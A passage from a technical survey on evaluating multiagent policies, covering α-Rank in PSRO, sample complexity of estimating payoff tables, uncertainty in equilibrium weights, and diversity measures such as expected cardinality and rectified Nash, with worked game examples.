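| Hare equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 3/4 | 3 | 3 |
| α-Rank, α = 0.1 and m = 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 3 |
| α-Rank, infinite α with equal noise | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |

α-Rank has therefore not removed the problem of choosing among equilibria. Its uniqueness comes from a model of how populations make mistakes, and an evaluator who reports its weights should be able to say why that model suits the partners the agent will meet. A simpler option is to report one score per sink. The stag-hunting agent would get 4 with stag hunters and 0 with hare hunters, which says more about it than any average.

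The finite-α version can also favour the more cooperative outcome. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player's pool contains only tit-for-tat and "always defect". Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and one who switches to "always defect" gets 14. Two defectors earn 10 each, and one who switches to tit-for-tat gets 9. A player therefore loses 16 points by leaving mutual tit-for-tat but only 1 by leaving mutual defection, so nearly all the weight goes to mutual tit-for-tat. In the one-round game, where cooperating and defecting are the only policies, all the weight goes to mutual defection.

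### α-Rank as a training target

In *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) extend PSRO to games with many players by using α-Rank as the meta-strategy solver. But they find that α-Rank can fail when the oracle returns ordinary best responses.

Their example is a symmetric zero-sum game with five policies. Policy X beats each of the others by a tiny margin, and the other four beat one another by large margins. The table below shows the row player's payoffs, with specific numbers in place of the original's symbols.

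| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.01 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.01 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.01 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.01 |
| **X** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the full game, X is the only sink, so α-Rank gives it all the weight. Starting from C, PSRO adds D, then A, then B, each time as the best response to the newest policy. With these four in the pool, PSRO stops adding policies, so it never reaches X.

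| | α-Rank weight in the pool | Payoff against the weighted pool | Share of the weighted pool it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.3 | −2.8 | 0.3 |
| **B** | 0.4 | −16.9 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 38.7 | 0.4 |
| **D** | 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| **X** | not in the pool | 0.01 | 1 |

(Muller and colleagues print weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which don't satisfy the chain's equations. The search gets stuck with either set.)

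C is the best response because of its huge win over B, but it is already in the pool, so the loop stops without finding X. This can happen because α-Rank's weights needn't form an equilibrium, so a policy already in the pool may exploit them. A Nash solver would avoid this problem, because no policy in the pool earns more than 0 against the pool's equilibrium. X earns 0.01, which makes it the best response, although a learned oracle could easily miss such a small gain.

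Muller and colleagues therefore change what the oracle looks for. Their preference-based best response is the policy σ that beats the largest weighted share of the pool, whatever the margin. If πᵢ is the weight on policy sᵢ, it maximises

Σᵢ πᵢ · 1[u(σ, sᵢ) > u(sᵢ, σ)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if σ earns more than sᵢ in their match and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table gives these scores, and X wins easily. This objective suits α-Rank because, when α is large, the chain flows from a policy towards whatever beats it.

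In a game with separate populations, a new policy counts as better in a given combination of policies if the player would gain by switching to it. The pool's meta-game may then have several sinks, and the oracle trains one new policy per player for each sink. In a Stag Hunt pool, it would train separately against stag hunters and hare hunters. The evaluator wouldn't have to decide how much weight to give each group, and the new policies might be more varied.

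For symmetric two-player games, Muller and colleagues prove that the preference-based loop always ends with at least part of the game's sink in the pool. A policy in the sink beats every policy outside it, so it scores 1 against a pool with no sink policies, and no policy in that pool can score as high. With separate populations, the loop can stop too early. In their three-player counterexample, reaching the only sink requires first adding a policy that scores lower than one already in the pool, so the oracle never adds it. If the oracle considers only new policies that score above zero, the pool ends up containing at least one complete sink, in games with any number of players.

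They also prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium that uses only policies with nonzero α-Rank weight. A pool that contains the whole sink therefore has full equilibrium coverage in such a game, but its response coverage can still be poor. In the five-strategy game, neither D nor T beats Rock, Paper or Scissors, so both have a preference score of zero and the loop adds neither.

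Training for this objective is easy when every match has a winner and a loser and the same two policies always produce the same result. The objective is then equivalent to maximising the chance of winning, which ordinary reinforcement learning can do. When results depend partly on chance, the two goals can differ. A policy that wins 51 per cent of its matches against every partner gets a preference score of 1. A policy that wins 90 per cent against nine of ten equally weighted partners and 40 per cent against the tenth has an average win rate of 85 per cent, but its preference score is only 0.9.

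Muller and colleagues tested the two oracles on random games with two to five players and up to 30 policies each, generating a million games of each size. The preference-based oracle consistently found more of what α-Rank would weight in the full game. In most runs, either more than 95 per cent or less than 5 per cent of the combinations in the pool's sinks also belonged to sinks of the full game. A better oracle therefore mostly made a run more likely to reach a sink of the full game at all.

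The poker experiments used ordinary best responses, so they test α-Rank as a solver but don't test the new oracle. In two-player Kuhn poker, a very small game, exploitability fell about as fast with α-Rank as with an exact Nash solver or projected replicator dynamics. α-Rank was also competitive in two-player Leduc poker. In three-player Leduc, it reduced exploitability fastest, and equal weights beat projected replicator dynamics for much of the run. Despite its failure in the five-policy example, α-Rank can evidently still be useful with ordinary best responses, at least in poker. But in the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, α-Rank was one of the five established solvers that the newer ones generally outperformed.

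In a preliminary result from simulated football with teams of three, agents from a PSRO run with α-Rank clearly beat agents from a run with equal weights. However, the two runs also used different rules to decide which agents to keep, and half the training in each was self-play, so the difference may not be due to the solver alone.

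## Estimating the payoff table, and how errors reach the weights

The weights in the last two sections were computed as if the payoff tables were exact. In practice, each cell is an average over simulated games, because chance usually affects the game, the policies or both. With K policies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ cells, and the evaluator must decide how many games to play for each cell.

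Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that works for any game with bounded payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average of g independent games misses the true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2gε²). In a table with C cells, the chance that at least one cell is that far out is at most C times as large, which is called a union bound. Setting this chance to δ and solving for g gives

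g = ln(2C/δ) / (2ε²)

Here are the costs for an error below 0.05 in every cell, with 95 per cent confidence over the whole table.

| Pool | Cells | Games per cell | Games in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 policies, two players | 400 | about 1,940 | 775,000 |
| 20 policies for each of three players | 8,000 | about 2,540 | 20 million |

Adding a third player raises the games per cell by only 600, because C is inside a logarithm, but it multiplies the number of cells by 20. Halving the error would quadruple the number of games needed. The calculation assumes one unknown number per cell, as in a two-player zero-sum game or a common-payoff game. If each player's payoff needs its own estimate, the games per cell rise to about 2,075 with two players and 2,755 with three.

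Symmetry reduces the number of games much more. In a symmetric zero-sum game with 20 policies, only 190 pairings need simulating, which lowers the total to about 340,000 games. With three interchangeable players, there are 1,540 different line-ups, and 3.7 million games are enough. These figures don't include training the partners.

Published tables often rest on far fewer games. Tuyls and colleagues analysed three versions of AlphaGo using between 63 and 133 games per pairing, which guarantees an error below 0.15 with only 78 per cent confidence. For a small table of Leduc poker policies, they played 100 games per cell and calculated that an error of 0.05 would take 886,000. That target is very strict because payoffs in their version run from −13 to 13, so 0.05 is 0.2 per cent of the range, and the number of games needed grows with the square of the range.

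Hoeffding's inequality also overstates the number of games needed when results vary little. Wellman and colleagues give an alternative, based on Bennett's inequality, that uses the largest variance in the table. For the 400-cell table, a largest variance of 0.01 would reduce the requirement from 1,940 games per cell to about 210. An evaluator can also remove some of the noise. In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, one simulation took seven hours of processor time, and much of the variation came from consumer demand. Adjusting each result to account for favourable or unfavourable demand reduced the amount of simulation needed by up to half. At seven hours a game, 775,000 games would take one processor about 600 years, and halving the number of games would still leave about 300.

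### What a payoff error does to an equilibrium

Suppose every estimated payoff û is within ε of the true payoff u, and σ is an equilibrium of the estimated table. If player i switches to some other policy π in the table, then

u(π, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ û(π, σ₋ᵢ) + ε ≤ û(σ) + ε ≤ u(σ) + 2ε

where each payoff is player i's. The outer steps each allow for one payoff error, and the middle step holds because σ is an equilibrium of the estimated table. Tuyls and colleagues prove this for any number of players. With an error of 0.05, nobody can gain more than 0.1 by switching to another policy in the table.

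The bound doesn't cover policies outside the table, such as Scissors when the pool contains only Rock and Paper, and running more simulations won't reveal them.

Even within this bound, the weights can jump, as they did in the section on Nash equilibrium. Suppose a pool has two partners, X and Y, and X wins 51 per cent of their matches. The equilibrium puts all its weight on X. If the estimate is 49 per cent, all the weight goes to Y. The regret is only one percentage point, because Y wins 50 per cent of its matches against itself and X would win 51 per cent against Y. But a tested agent that beats X 90 per cent of the time and Y 30 per cent of the time now scores 30 instead of 90.

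In games with several equilibria, noise can also create equilibria that don't exist in the true game. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and checked all 27 combinations of bidding strategies in each. With 100 simulations per combination, many of the approximate equilibria they found were spurious, and the number of spurious ones fell steadily as they increased the simulations to 1,000. If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, each true equilibrium has a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated table, so an evaluator who keeps every mixture with regret up to 2ε won't discard a true equilibrium.

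### One reversed arrow in α-Rank

When α is very large, α-Rank uses only which of two payoffs is larger, so a small error either changes nothing or reverses an arrow in the chain. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, illustrate this with four agents. Two good agents win every match against two bad ones, and the second good agent beats the first 55 per cent of the time, so the second should get all the weight. But if the two good agents play each other 100 times, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the first wins more often and gets all the weight instead. Mistakes about which of the two evenly matched bad agents is better cannot affect the weights.

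Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculate how many games are needed to get every arrow right. Let Δ be the smallest difference between any two payoffs that the chain compares. If every estimate is within Δ/2 of the true payoff, no pair can be in the wrong order. For 20 policies and two players, with payoffs between 0 and 1, a Δ of 0.1 requires about 2,075 games per cell, and a Δ of 0.01 requires about 207,000. No finite number of games can settle an exact tie.

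A finite α avoids the jump because the weights change smoothly with the payoffs. Rowland and colleagues prove a bound for this case too, but it is far too loose for planning how many games to play. For two players with two policies each, payoffs between −1 and 1, α = 0.1 and populations of 50, their formula requires more than 10²⁰ games per cell to get every weight within 0.05. In their simulations of larger games, around 1,000 games per cell gave reasonably accurate weights.

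### Playing more games where the order is in doubt

An evaluator doesn't know the payoff gaps in advance, but can learn from early results which comparisons are close. ResponseGraphUCB, the algorithm that Rowland and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. List every pair of cells whose order α-Rank needs.
2. Simulate a game for a cell in one of the unresolved pairs, and update that cell's average and confidence interval.
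3. Remove a pair from the list once its two intervals no longer overlap.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

With suitably chosen intervals, all the arrows are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of games needed grows roughly with 1/Δ², so one very close pair can still account for most of the games played.

Rowland and colleagues tested the algorithm on random two-player games, a payoff table for ten simulated football agents, and three-player Kuhn poker. In each case they drew noisy results from a known table, so they could count the wrong arrows. On the random games, a version with looser stopping rules needed roughly a tenth as many samples as the others and still made few errors.

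The football table was harder. It has only 100 cells but 900 comparisons, and the versions with strict stopping rules used the whole budget of 100,000 games. Some of them made more errors when the tolerance δ was stricter, because they kept simulating one pair until they had resolved it. A few close pairs used most of the budget and left little for the rest. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore do better by accepting less certainty about each pair.

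Rashid and colleagues object that ResponseGraphUCB is designed to resolve every comparison, including those that can't change the weights. In their four-agent game, it uses many simulations on the two bad agents. Their method starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff tables. For each cell, it generates several hypothetical results, updates the distribution as if each had occurred, and calculates how uncertain the α-Rank weights would still be. It then simulates the cell expected to reduce that uncertainty most.

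This concentrated the games on the good agents. The benefit over ResponseGraphUCB was small with four agents, but clear with three good agents and five bad ones. It was larger still when both methods could assume that the bad agents were interchangeable. However, choosing one cell in a four-by-four table took 80,000 computations of α-Rank. That is reasonable if each match takes hours, as in the video game Dota 2, but wasteful if a match takes a millisecond. All the tests used invented payoff tables.

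The saving also depends on using α-Rank for the final score. If the evaluator later weights all partners equally to rank the agents in the table, the neglected matches between bad agents matter as much as any others.

### Filling cells without simulating them

Predicting some cells from the rest reduces the number of games to play. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) do this for two-player games in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*. They reason that agents with similar skills tend to get similar payoffs against others. A table has low rank if a few numbers per policy determine all its cells. For example, in a purely transitive game with 20 policies, 20 ratings determine all 400 cells, because each payoff is the difference between two ratings.

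These predictions are least reliable for partners that expose an unusual weakness. In the five-strategy game, D loses by 0.5 to Rock, Paper and Scissors, and T draws with all three. If nobody has simulated D against T, a model based on ratings predicts that D will lose by 0.5, but D wins by 1. A more flexible low-rank model can't determine this payoff either, because the table has rank 4 whatever the value is.

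Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, combine prediction with a rule for choosing what to simulate. Their games have an attacker and a defender, and their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling or RWPS, fills in the table during each round of PSRO. Several small neural networks predict the missing payoffs from a description of the two policies, such as how each acts in a fixed set of situations. They train on every cell simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds. RWPS then scores each missing cell by

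p̃ᵢ q̃ⱼ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is how much the networks disagree about the cell, and p̃ᵢ and q̃ⱼ are the approximate equilibrium weights of its two policies. To get these weights, RWPS solves many plausible versions of the table, averages the equilibria, and adds a little weight to every policy. It usually simulates the cell with the highest score and occasionally picks one at random, because the networks may agree on a wrong prediction.

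The reason for using equilibrium weights is a sharper version of the 2ε bound. If eᵢⱼ is the error in the defender's payoff and qⱼ the attacker's equilibrium weight on policy j, the defender's regret is at most

2 maxᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ |eᵢⱼ|

An error of 0.5 against an attacker policy with no weight therefore adds nothing to the bound. Let s_D and s_A be the numbers of defender and attacker policies that have weight, out of n_D and n_A. Once the evaluator has simulated every policy against all the opponents with weight, which takes

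n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

cells, errors in the remaining cells can't affect either player's regret. How much this saves depends on the game. For 21 policies per player, it is 80 of 441 cells if two policies per player have weight, and 360 if twelve do.

Lanier and colleagues ran PSRO for twelve rounds and could simulate about 5 per cent of the payoff table per round. In one test game, each policy had a hidden quality that determined its payoffs, and the networks received a description that revealed it. The other was Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. The results table shows the final exploitability, here the larger of the two players' regrets, as a fraction of the payoff range.

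| How the table was filled | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto | Simulated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Random cells, with an average value elsewhere | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Every cell simulated | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

Minimum-regret-first search, an older method, looks for a combination of policies that no tested deviation improves on much, then simulates another deviation from it. RWPS clearly beat it on both games. Simulating every cell did better than RWPS on Blotto, where many policies have equilibrium weight, but the difference on the other game was too small to be sure of. Prediction accounted for 62 per cent of RWPS's improvement over simulating random cells, and the choice of cells accounted for the rest.

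On two network-defence simulators, RWPS also had the lowest exploitability at the smallest budgets. In one of them, where attackers plant instructions in material that language-model agents read, RWPS needed one new cell to reach a level of exploitability that took four when it chose cells at random. On a third simulator, every method that simulated new cells did equally well. Lanier and colleagues also report that minimum-regret-first search is stronger at low budgets when the pool is fixed, because RWPS then has no earlier rounds to learn from. This applies to an evaluator who already has a finished pool.

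The guarantee covers only regret. In the five-strategy game, suppose both players' equilibrium weight is on Rock, Paper and Scissors. The formula then gives 21 of the 25 cells, leaving out the four matches of D and T against themselves and each other. The evaluator could therefore satisfy the condition without simulating D against T, the only pairing that exposes T. For a partner pool, it seems wiser to use predictions when choosing training targets and to simulate any cell that enters a tested agent's final score.

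### Reporting uncertainty in the weights

The simplest way to see how noise affects the weights is to resample the recorded games. For each cell of the payoff table, the evaluator draws from that cell's games with replacement, taking as many as were originally played, and averages the results. The evaluator then recalculates the weights and the tested agent's score from the new table. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the weights and score could vary.

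Wellman and colleagues describe a resampling method for measuring regret, which Wiedenbeck and colleagues proposed in 2014. In a small auction game with 20 simulations per cell, the theoretical bound allowed payoff errors of up to 5.63, and therefore a regret of over 11. Fifty resampled tables gave an average regret of 0.24, and 95 per cent of them gave a regret below 0.72. The true regret was 0.01. Resampling can be much more informative than a worst-case bound, although it doesn't offer the same guarantee.

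A mean and a margin of error can be misleading for weights. Suppose X has won 52 of 100 matches against Y. X gets all the weight in about 62 per cent of resampled tables, Y gets it all in about 31 per cent, and the rest are ties. An agent that beats X 90 per cent of the time and Y 30 per cent has an average weighted score of about 69 across these tables, but its score in nearly every table is either 90 or 30. The evaluator should report those two scores and how often each occurs.

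Resampling also fails when one side has won every recorded match. If a partner has won 20 out of 20, every resample gives 20 out of 20, even though its true win rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent. A confidence interval designed for win rates, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval that Rowland and colleagues use in some versions of their algorithm, avoids this problem.

Intervals for the payoffs can also give a guaranteed range for the weights. For α-Rank with a very large α, Rowland and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest weight that each combination of policies could have under any table within the intervals. A combination's weight is 1 divided by the average time the chain takes to return to it, so they point the uncertain arrows in whichever directions make that time longest or shortest. If the order of the two good agents in the earlier example is still unresolved, each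 agent's weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

We can compute a similar range for Nash weights in a symmetric game scored by win rates. If every estimate is within ε of the true win rate, the true equilibrium is among the mixtures that no partner beats more than 50 per cent + ε of the time in the estimated table. Linear programming finds the tested agent's lowest and highest possible scores under those mixtures. For X and Y with an error of 5 points, the range is 30 to 90.

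All these methods assume a fixed pool. During PSRO, however, noise in the payoff table also affects which mixture the next partner trains against. Measuring how much the tested agent's score depends on this effect requires repeated runs with new seeds.

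## Searching for different partners and measuring coverage

Even an accurate payoff table can leave out partners that matter. Some researchers have therefore changed the search to reward new policies for being different as well as for winning. To judge whether this helps, we need to measure the pool as a whole, and the available measures track different kinds of coverage.

### Population exploitability

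As a formula, population exploitability is

PE(Π) = min_{σ ∈ Δ(Π)} Σᵢ [max_π uᵢ(π, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)]

Here Π is the pool and Δ(Π) is the set of mixtures over it. The mixture σ has to come from the pool, but the attacking policy π can be any policy in the full game. With Rock and Paper in the pool, the best mixture is one third Rock and two thirds Paper. Paper and Scissors each have an expected payoff of 1/3 against it, so the sum over both players is 2/3.

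*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that in two-player zero-sum games, this number is zero exactly when the pool contains an equilibrium of the full game. It also proves that adding policies never raises this number, though doing so can raise the exploitability of the pool's own equilibrium. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages over the players instead of adding, and uses the measure to choose new policies, which the next section covers.

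The abbreviation PE can be misleading because Liu and colleagues use it in their 2021 paper on diversity for "population effectivity", the payoff that the best mixture of one player's pool guarantees against any opponent. Higher effectivity is better. Suppose one player's pool contains Rock, Paper and Scissors and the other's contains only Rock. The equilibrium of that meta-game is Paper against Rock, with an exploitability of 2. Effectivity is 0 for the first player, whose pool is complete, and −1 for the second. Population exploitability is the negative of their sum, so here it is 1.

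In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) recommend the same idea for games in general. Their minimum-regret constrained profile is the combination of mixtures from the pool with the lowest total regret in the full game. In a two-player zero-sum game, this lowest regret is the population exploitability. There the players' payoffs uᵢ(σ) cancel out of the formula, so linear programming can find the minimum if the full payoff table is known. In other games they don't cancel, and a search can get stuck at a combination that no small change improves. Every regret calculation also needs a best response in the full game, which may take days of training.

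Because this takes a lot of computation, researchers often report the regret of whatever mixture their meta-strategy solver returns. Wang and colleagues use a three-strategy game to show how this can mislead. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Starting from A, double oracle and fictitious play both add C, so their pools are identical. Double oracle puts all the weight on C. B earns 2 against C, so exploitability is 4. Fictitious play weights A and C equally, and C earns 1.5 against that mixture, so exploitability is 3. Despite its lower exploitability, fictitious play next adds a second copy of C, while double oracle adds B and reaches the equilibrium. Before that step, population exploitability is about 2.45 for both methods because their pools are identical.

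Wang and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of pooling the policies from all the methods under comparison and calculating regret only against those. They found that mixtures with high regret in the full game can have low regret in the combined pool.

All these measures track equilibrium coverage.

### The gamescape

Balduzzi and colleagues argue in their 2019 paper on open-ended learning that a pool needs more than an equilibrium. If a game had a move that forces a draw, a pool with only that move would contain an equilibrium, even though the rest of the game might have many strategies and counters worth finding. They also compare pools that each contain a rock, a paper and a scissors, but win by different margins. Every pool has a mixture that breaks even against anyone, so no pool beats another. But the pool with the larger margins earns more from an opponent that only plays rock.

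Their alternative is the gamescape, the set of all payoff rows that mixtures of the pool's policies can produce. Each row of the payoff table lists what one policy earns against every policy in the pool, and a mixture's row is the weighted average of its policies' rows. In rock-paper-scissors, the gamescape is a triangle with corners at (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). Adding a copy of a policy leaves the shape unchanged.

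A larger gamescape means that the pool's policies get a wider range of payoffs, but it does not necessarily increase response coverage. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a policy that plays Rock 99 per cent of the time and Scissors 1 per cent, and another that plays Rock 98 per cent and Scissors 2 per cent. Their payoff rows differ, but Paper is the best response to both.

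### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues want a measure that gives little credit for such near-copies. They borrow a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that physicists developed for particles that repel one another. If M is the pool's payoff table, the chance of drawing a particular subset of policies is proportional to the determinant of the matching part of MMᵀ. Policies with similar rows make that determinant small, so they seldom appear together. The measure is the average number of policies in a draw:

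Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹) = Σᵢ λᵢ / (1 + λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ. Each nonzero eigenvalue represents an independent way the rows vary and adds less than 1 to the expected cardinality, however large it is. For rock-paper-scissors the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, so the expected cardinality is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5.

Adding a second Rock to the pool makes the eigenvalues 5, 5, 0 and 0 and raises the measure to 1.67, although the clone adds nothing new. Perez Nieves and colleagues calculate this figure in an appendix, for a different purpose. They describe being well-defined for pools with duplicates as an advantage of their measure. It is an advantage over the determinant for the whole pool, which would drop to zero, but the measure can still rise when someone adds a clone.

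Whether this happens depends on how the table is scaled, and the paper uses three versions. The main definition uses the raw payoffs. The second version scales every row to length 1, and the paper claims that the measure then can't exceed half the rank of the table. Rock-paper-scissors has rank 2, so its limit would be 1, but its scaled value is 1.2, and adding the second Rock raises that to 1.325. The proof only covers tables whose rows are at right angles to one another. The third version, which the paper uses with α-Rank, divides the table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This version gives rock-paper-scissors a value of 0.67 with or without the second Rock.

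Even the third version isn't clone-proof in general. In the five-strategy game from the section on PSRO, adding a second copy of D raises the expected cardinality from 0.791 to 0.799. The raw version also depends on the payoff units, since multiplying every payoff by ten raises the value for rock-paper-scissors from 1.5 to 1.99. An evaluator who wants to use expected cardinality should therefore merge duplicates first and report the scaling.

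The next table applies the measures to pools from the five-strategy game. D loses 0.5 to each of Rock, Paper and Scissors but beats T, which draws with those three. The rank of the payoff table determines how many dimensions the gamescape needs. The only possible best replies to a single strategy are Rock, Paper, Scissors and D. The last column shows whether the pool has, for each of these four, a partner to which that strategy is a best reply.

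| Pool | Population exploitability | Rank | Expected cardinality | Full response coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 0 | 2 | 1.50 | No |
| The same and a second Rock | 0 | 2 | 1.67 | No |
| The same three and D | 0 | 4 | 2.36 | No |
| The same three and T | 0 | 2 | 1.50 | Yes |
| The same three, D and T | 0 | 4 | 2.77 | Yes |

Adding T completes the response coverage but doesn't change any of the three numbers. T's payoffs against Rock, Paper and Scissors are all zero, the same as those of an even mix of the three, so a measure based on payoffs can't detect T until the pool also includes D, which beats it. Adding D raises the rank and the expected cardinality without completing the response coverage. None of the measures tracks behaviour coverage, because they are computed only from payoffs.

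### Rectified Nash

In the algorithm that Balduzzi and colleagues call rectified Nash, every policy with weight in the pool's equilibrium gets further training. Its opponents are the ones it already beats or ties with, weighted by the equilibrium. The algorithm aims to increase a quantity called effective diversity,

pᵀ⌊A⌋₊p

where A is the payoff table, p holds the equilibrium weights, and ⌊A⌋₊ is the table with every negative entry replaced by zero.

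The slogan is that agents should "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses". Training a rock-like policy against scissors makes it beat scissors more decisively, which enlarges the gamescape. Training it against paper would make it more like scissors. If all three policies trained against the ones that beat them, they would become more alike and the gamescape would shrink.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash on Colonel Blotto, with three areas and ten coins, and on differentiable Lotto, a smooth variant of the game. With the same number of oracle calls, it produced stronger pools than ordinary PSRO, uniform weights or self-play. In Lotto, it was the only method that enlarged the gamescape in every round. The comparison excludes the computation needed to fill the payoff table, which is greater for methods that add several policies per round. Balduzzi and colleagues also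 warn that rectified Nash can fill the pool with narrow specialists if each policy has its own weakness and exploiting it doesn't help against any other policy.

A counterexample from McAleer and colleagues, which Perez Nieves and colleagues repeat, shows that rectified Nash can stop too early. It adds a fourth strategy, X, to rock-paper-scissors, and X earns 0.4 against each of the others. Starting from Rock, Paper or Scissors, rectified Nash never finds X. Once all three are in the pool, Rock trains against an even mix of Rock and Scissors. Rock is already the best response to that mix, earning 0.5 where X would earn 0.4. Paper and Scissors are also the best responses to the mixes they train against, so no new strategy joins the pool. Ordinary PSRO would add X at this point, because X earns 0.4 against the equilibrium mix of the three and nothing in the pool earns more than 0.

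Rectified Nash won't find D either, since D doesn't beat any member of a pool of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Adding D and T by hand lowers effective diversity from 1/3 to 3/16, because the most even equilibrium of the five-policy pool gives a quarter of the weight to T, which draws with the other weighted policies. Rectified Nash is the least useful of the diversity methods for finding weak but revealing partners.

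### A bonus for expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues keep the usual payoff objective and add their measure as a bonus. The new policy maximises

Σⱼ σⱼ u(π, πⱼ) + τ · Diversity(Π ∪ {π})

where τ sets the size of the bonus. They reason that ordinary PSRO tends to rediscover policies it already has, and that a bonus for difference moves it on. They claim a proof that each new policy strictly enlarges the gamescape. This can't hold in every game. In plain rock-paper-scissors, for instance, no policy can enlarge the gamescape of a pool that already has all three.

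Their largest test used the payoff table of 888 policies from the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Their method had the lowest exploitability of the solvers compared and needed fewer than 50 of the policies. In the same test on 27 other tables from real games, it got close to zero exploitability in almost all of them. These results are good evidence that a small pool can provide equilibrium coverage, but an evaluator may still want some of the policies that the method left out.

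Unlike rectified Nash, this method can add a partner that loses. With Rock, Paper and Scissors in the pool, D earns −0.5 and brings the expected cardinality to 2.36, while a second Rock earns 0 and brings it to 1.67. D has the higher total if τ is above about 0.72. Below that, the second Rock scores highest, which the bonus was supposed to prevent. The convergence proof for the related version of fictitious play requires τ to shrink to zero, and a small τ would keep D out.

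Perez Nieves and colleagues also studied a random game with 150 strategies, 25 of them very weak. A simpler bonus based on the overall size of the payoffs kept adding the weak strategies. Expected cardinality would add at most one of them, because the rest would then be too similar to it. An evaluator would want roughly one weak partner of each kind, provided that policies with similar payoffs against the pool also have similar effects on the tested agent.

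### Rewarding behaviour and responses together

Liu and colleagues point out that payoffs and conduct can come apart. A small change of policy can completely change the result, as one wrong turn in a maze does, and quite different policies can get the same result. They therefore use two bonuses. The new policy maximises

u(π, σ) + λ₁ · D_f(ρ_π ‖ ρ_σ) + λ₂ · min_β ‖Mᵀβ − m‖²

The first bonus rewards behavioural diversity. It uses D_f, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare how often each combination of situation and actions occurs when the new policy plays (ρ_π) and when the current equilibrium mixture plays (ρ_σ). Nobody can compute this difference exactly in a large game, so Liu and colleagues train a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on situations and actions from the current mixture. The trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar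 combinations, and the new policy earns extra reward for reaching them.

The second bonus rewards response diversity. It is the squared distance from the new policy's row of payoffs to the gamescape, the set of payoff rows that mixtures of the existing policies can produce.

In one test game, each player picks a point on a plane with several humps, and a good pool has to cover all of them. The table shows the exploitability of each method's final mixture and the effectivity of its pool against a weak and a strong attacker. The methods in the last three rows build on Pipeline-PSRO, which trains several best responses in parallel.

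| Method | Exploitability | Effectivity, weak attacker | Effectivity, strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 | −0.021 | −0.546 |
| Rectified Nash | 0.549 | −0.021 | −0.546 |
| Pipeline-PSRO, no bonus | 0.132 | 0.402 | −0.125 |
| Expected cardinality bonus | 0.132 | 0.405 | −0.123 |
| Pipeline-PSRO, response bonus | 0.138 | 0.404 | −0.124 |
| Pipeline-PSRO, behaviour bonus | 0.411 | 0.402 | −0.126 |
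| Pipeline-PSRO, both bonuses | 0.133 | 0.405 | −0.122 |

The pool with both diversity bonuses has the highest effectivity against the strong attacker, but it beats Pipeline-PSRO with no bonus by only 0.003, while plain PSRO and Pipeline-PSRO differ by 0.42. The bonuses therefore contributed very little in this game, even though Liu and colleagues tuned λ₁ and λ₂ extensively.

The row for the behaviour bonus shows why it matters to measure the pool as well as its final mixture. That mixture is about three times as exploitable as the other mixtures built on Pipeline-PSRO, but its pool is almost as good as their pools. An evaluator who looked only at exploitability would have rejected a usable pool.

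In a symmetric zero-sum game, true effectivity can't be above zero, because the opponent can always play an equilibrium strategy. The positive values against the weak attacker in the two effectivity columns are therefore errors, caused by a search for attackers that was far too weak.

Liu and colleagues also tried simulated football with eleven players a side, where exploitability was too hard to estimate. The policies trained with both bonuses had the best goal difference against the game's built-in opponents and won about 60 per cent of their matches against the other methods' policies. These results are evidence of strong play, but not much evidence about coverage.

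In the five-strategy game, the response bonus can add D to the pool. D's row against Rock, Paper and Scissors is (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5), at a squared distance of 0.75 from the gamescape, so the bonus outweighs D's losses if λ₂ is above 2/3. T's row is already inside the gamescape, so its bonus is zero.

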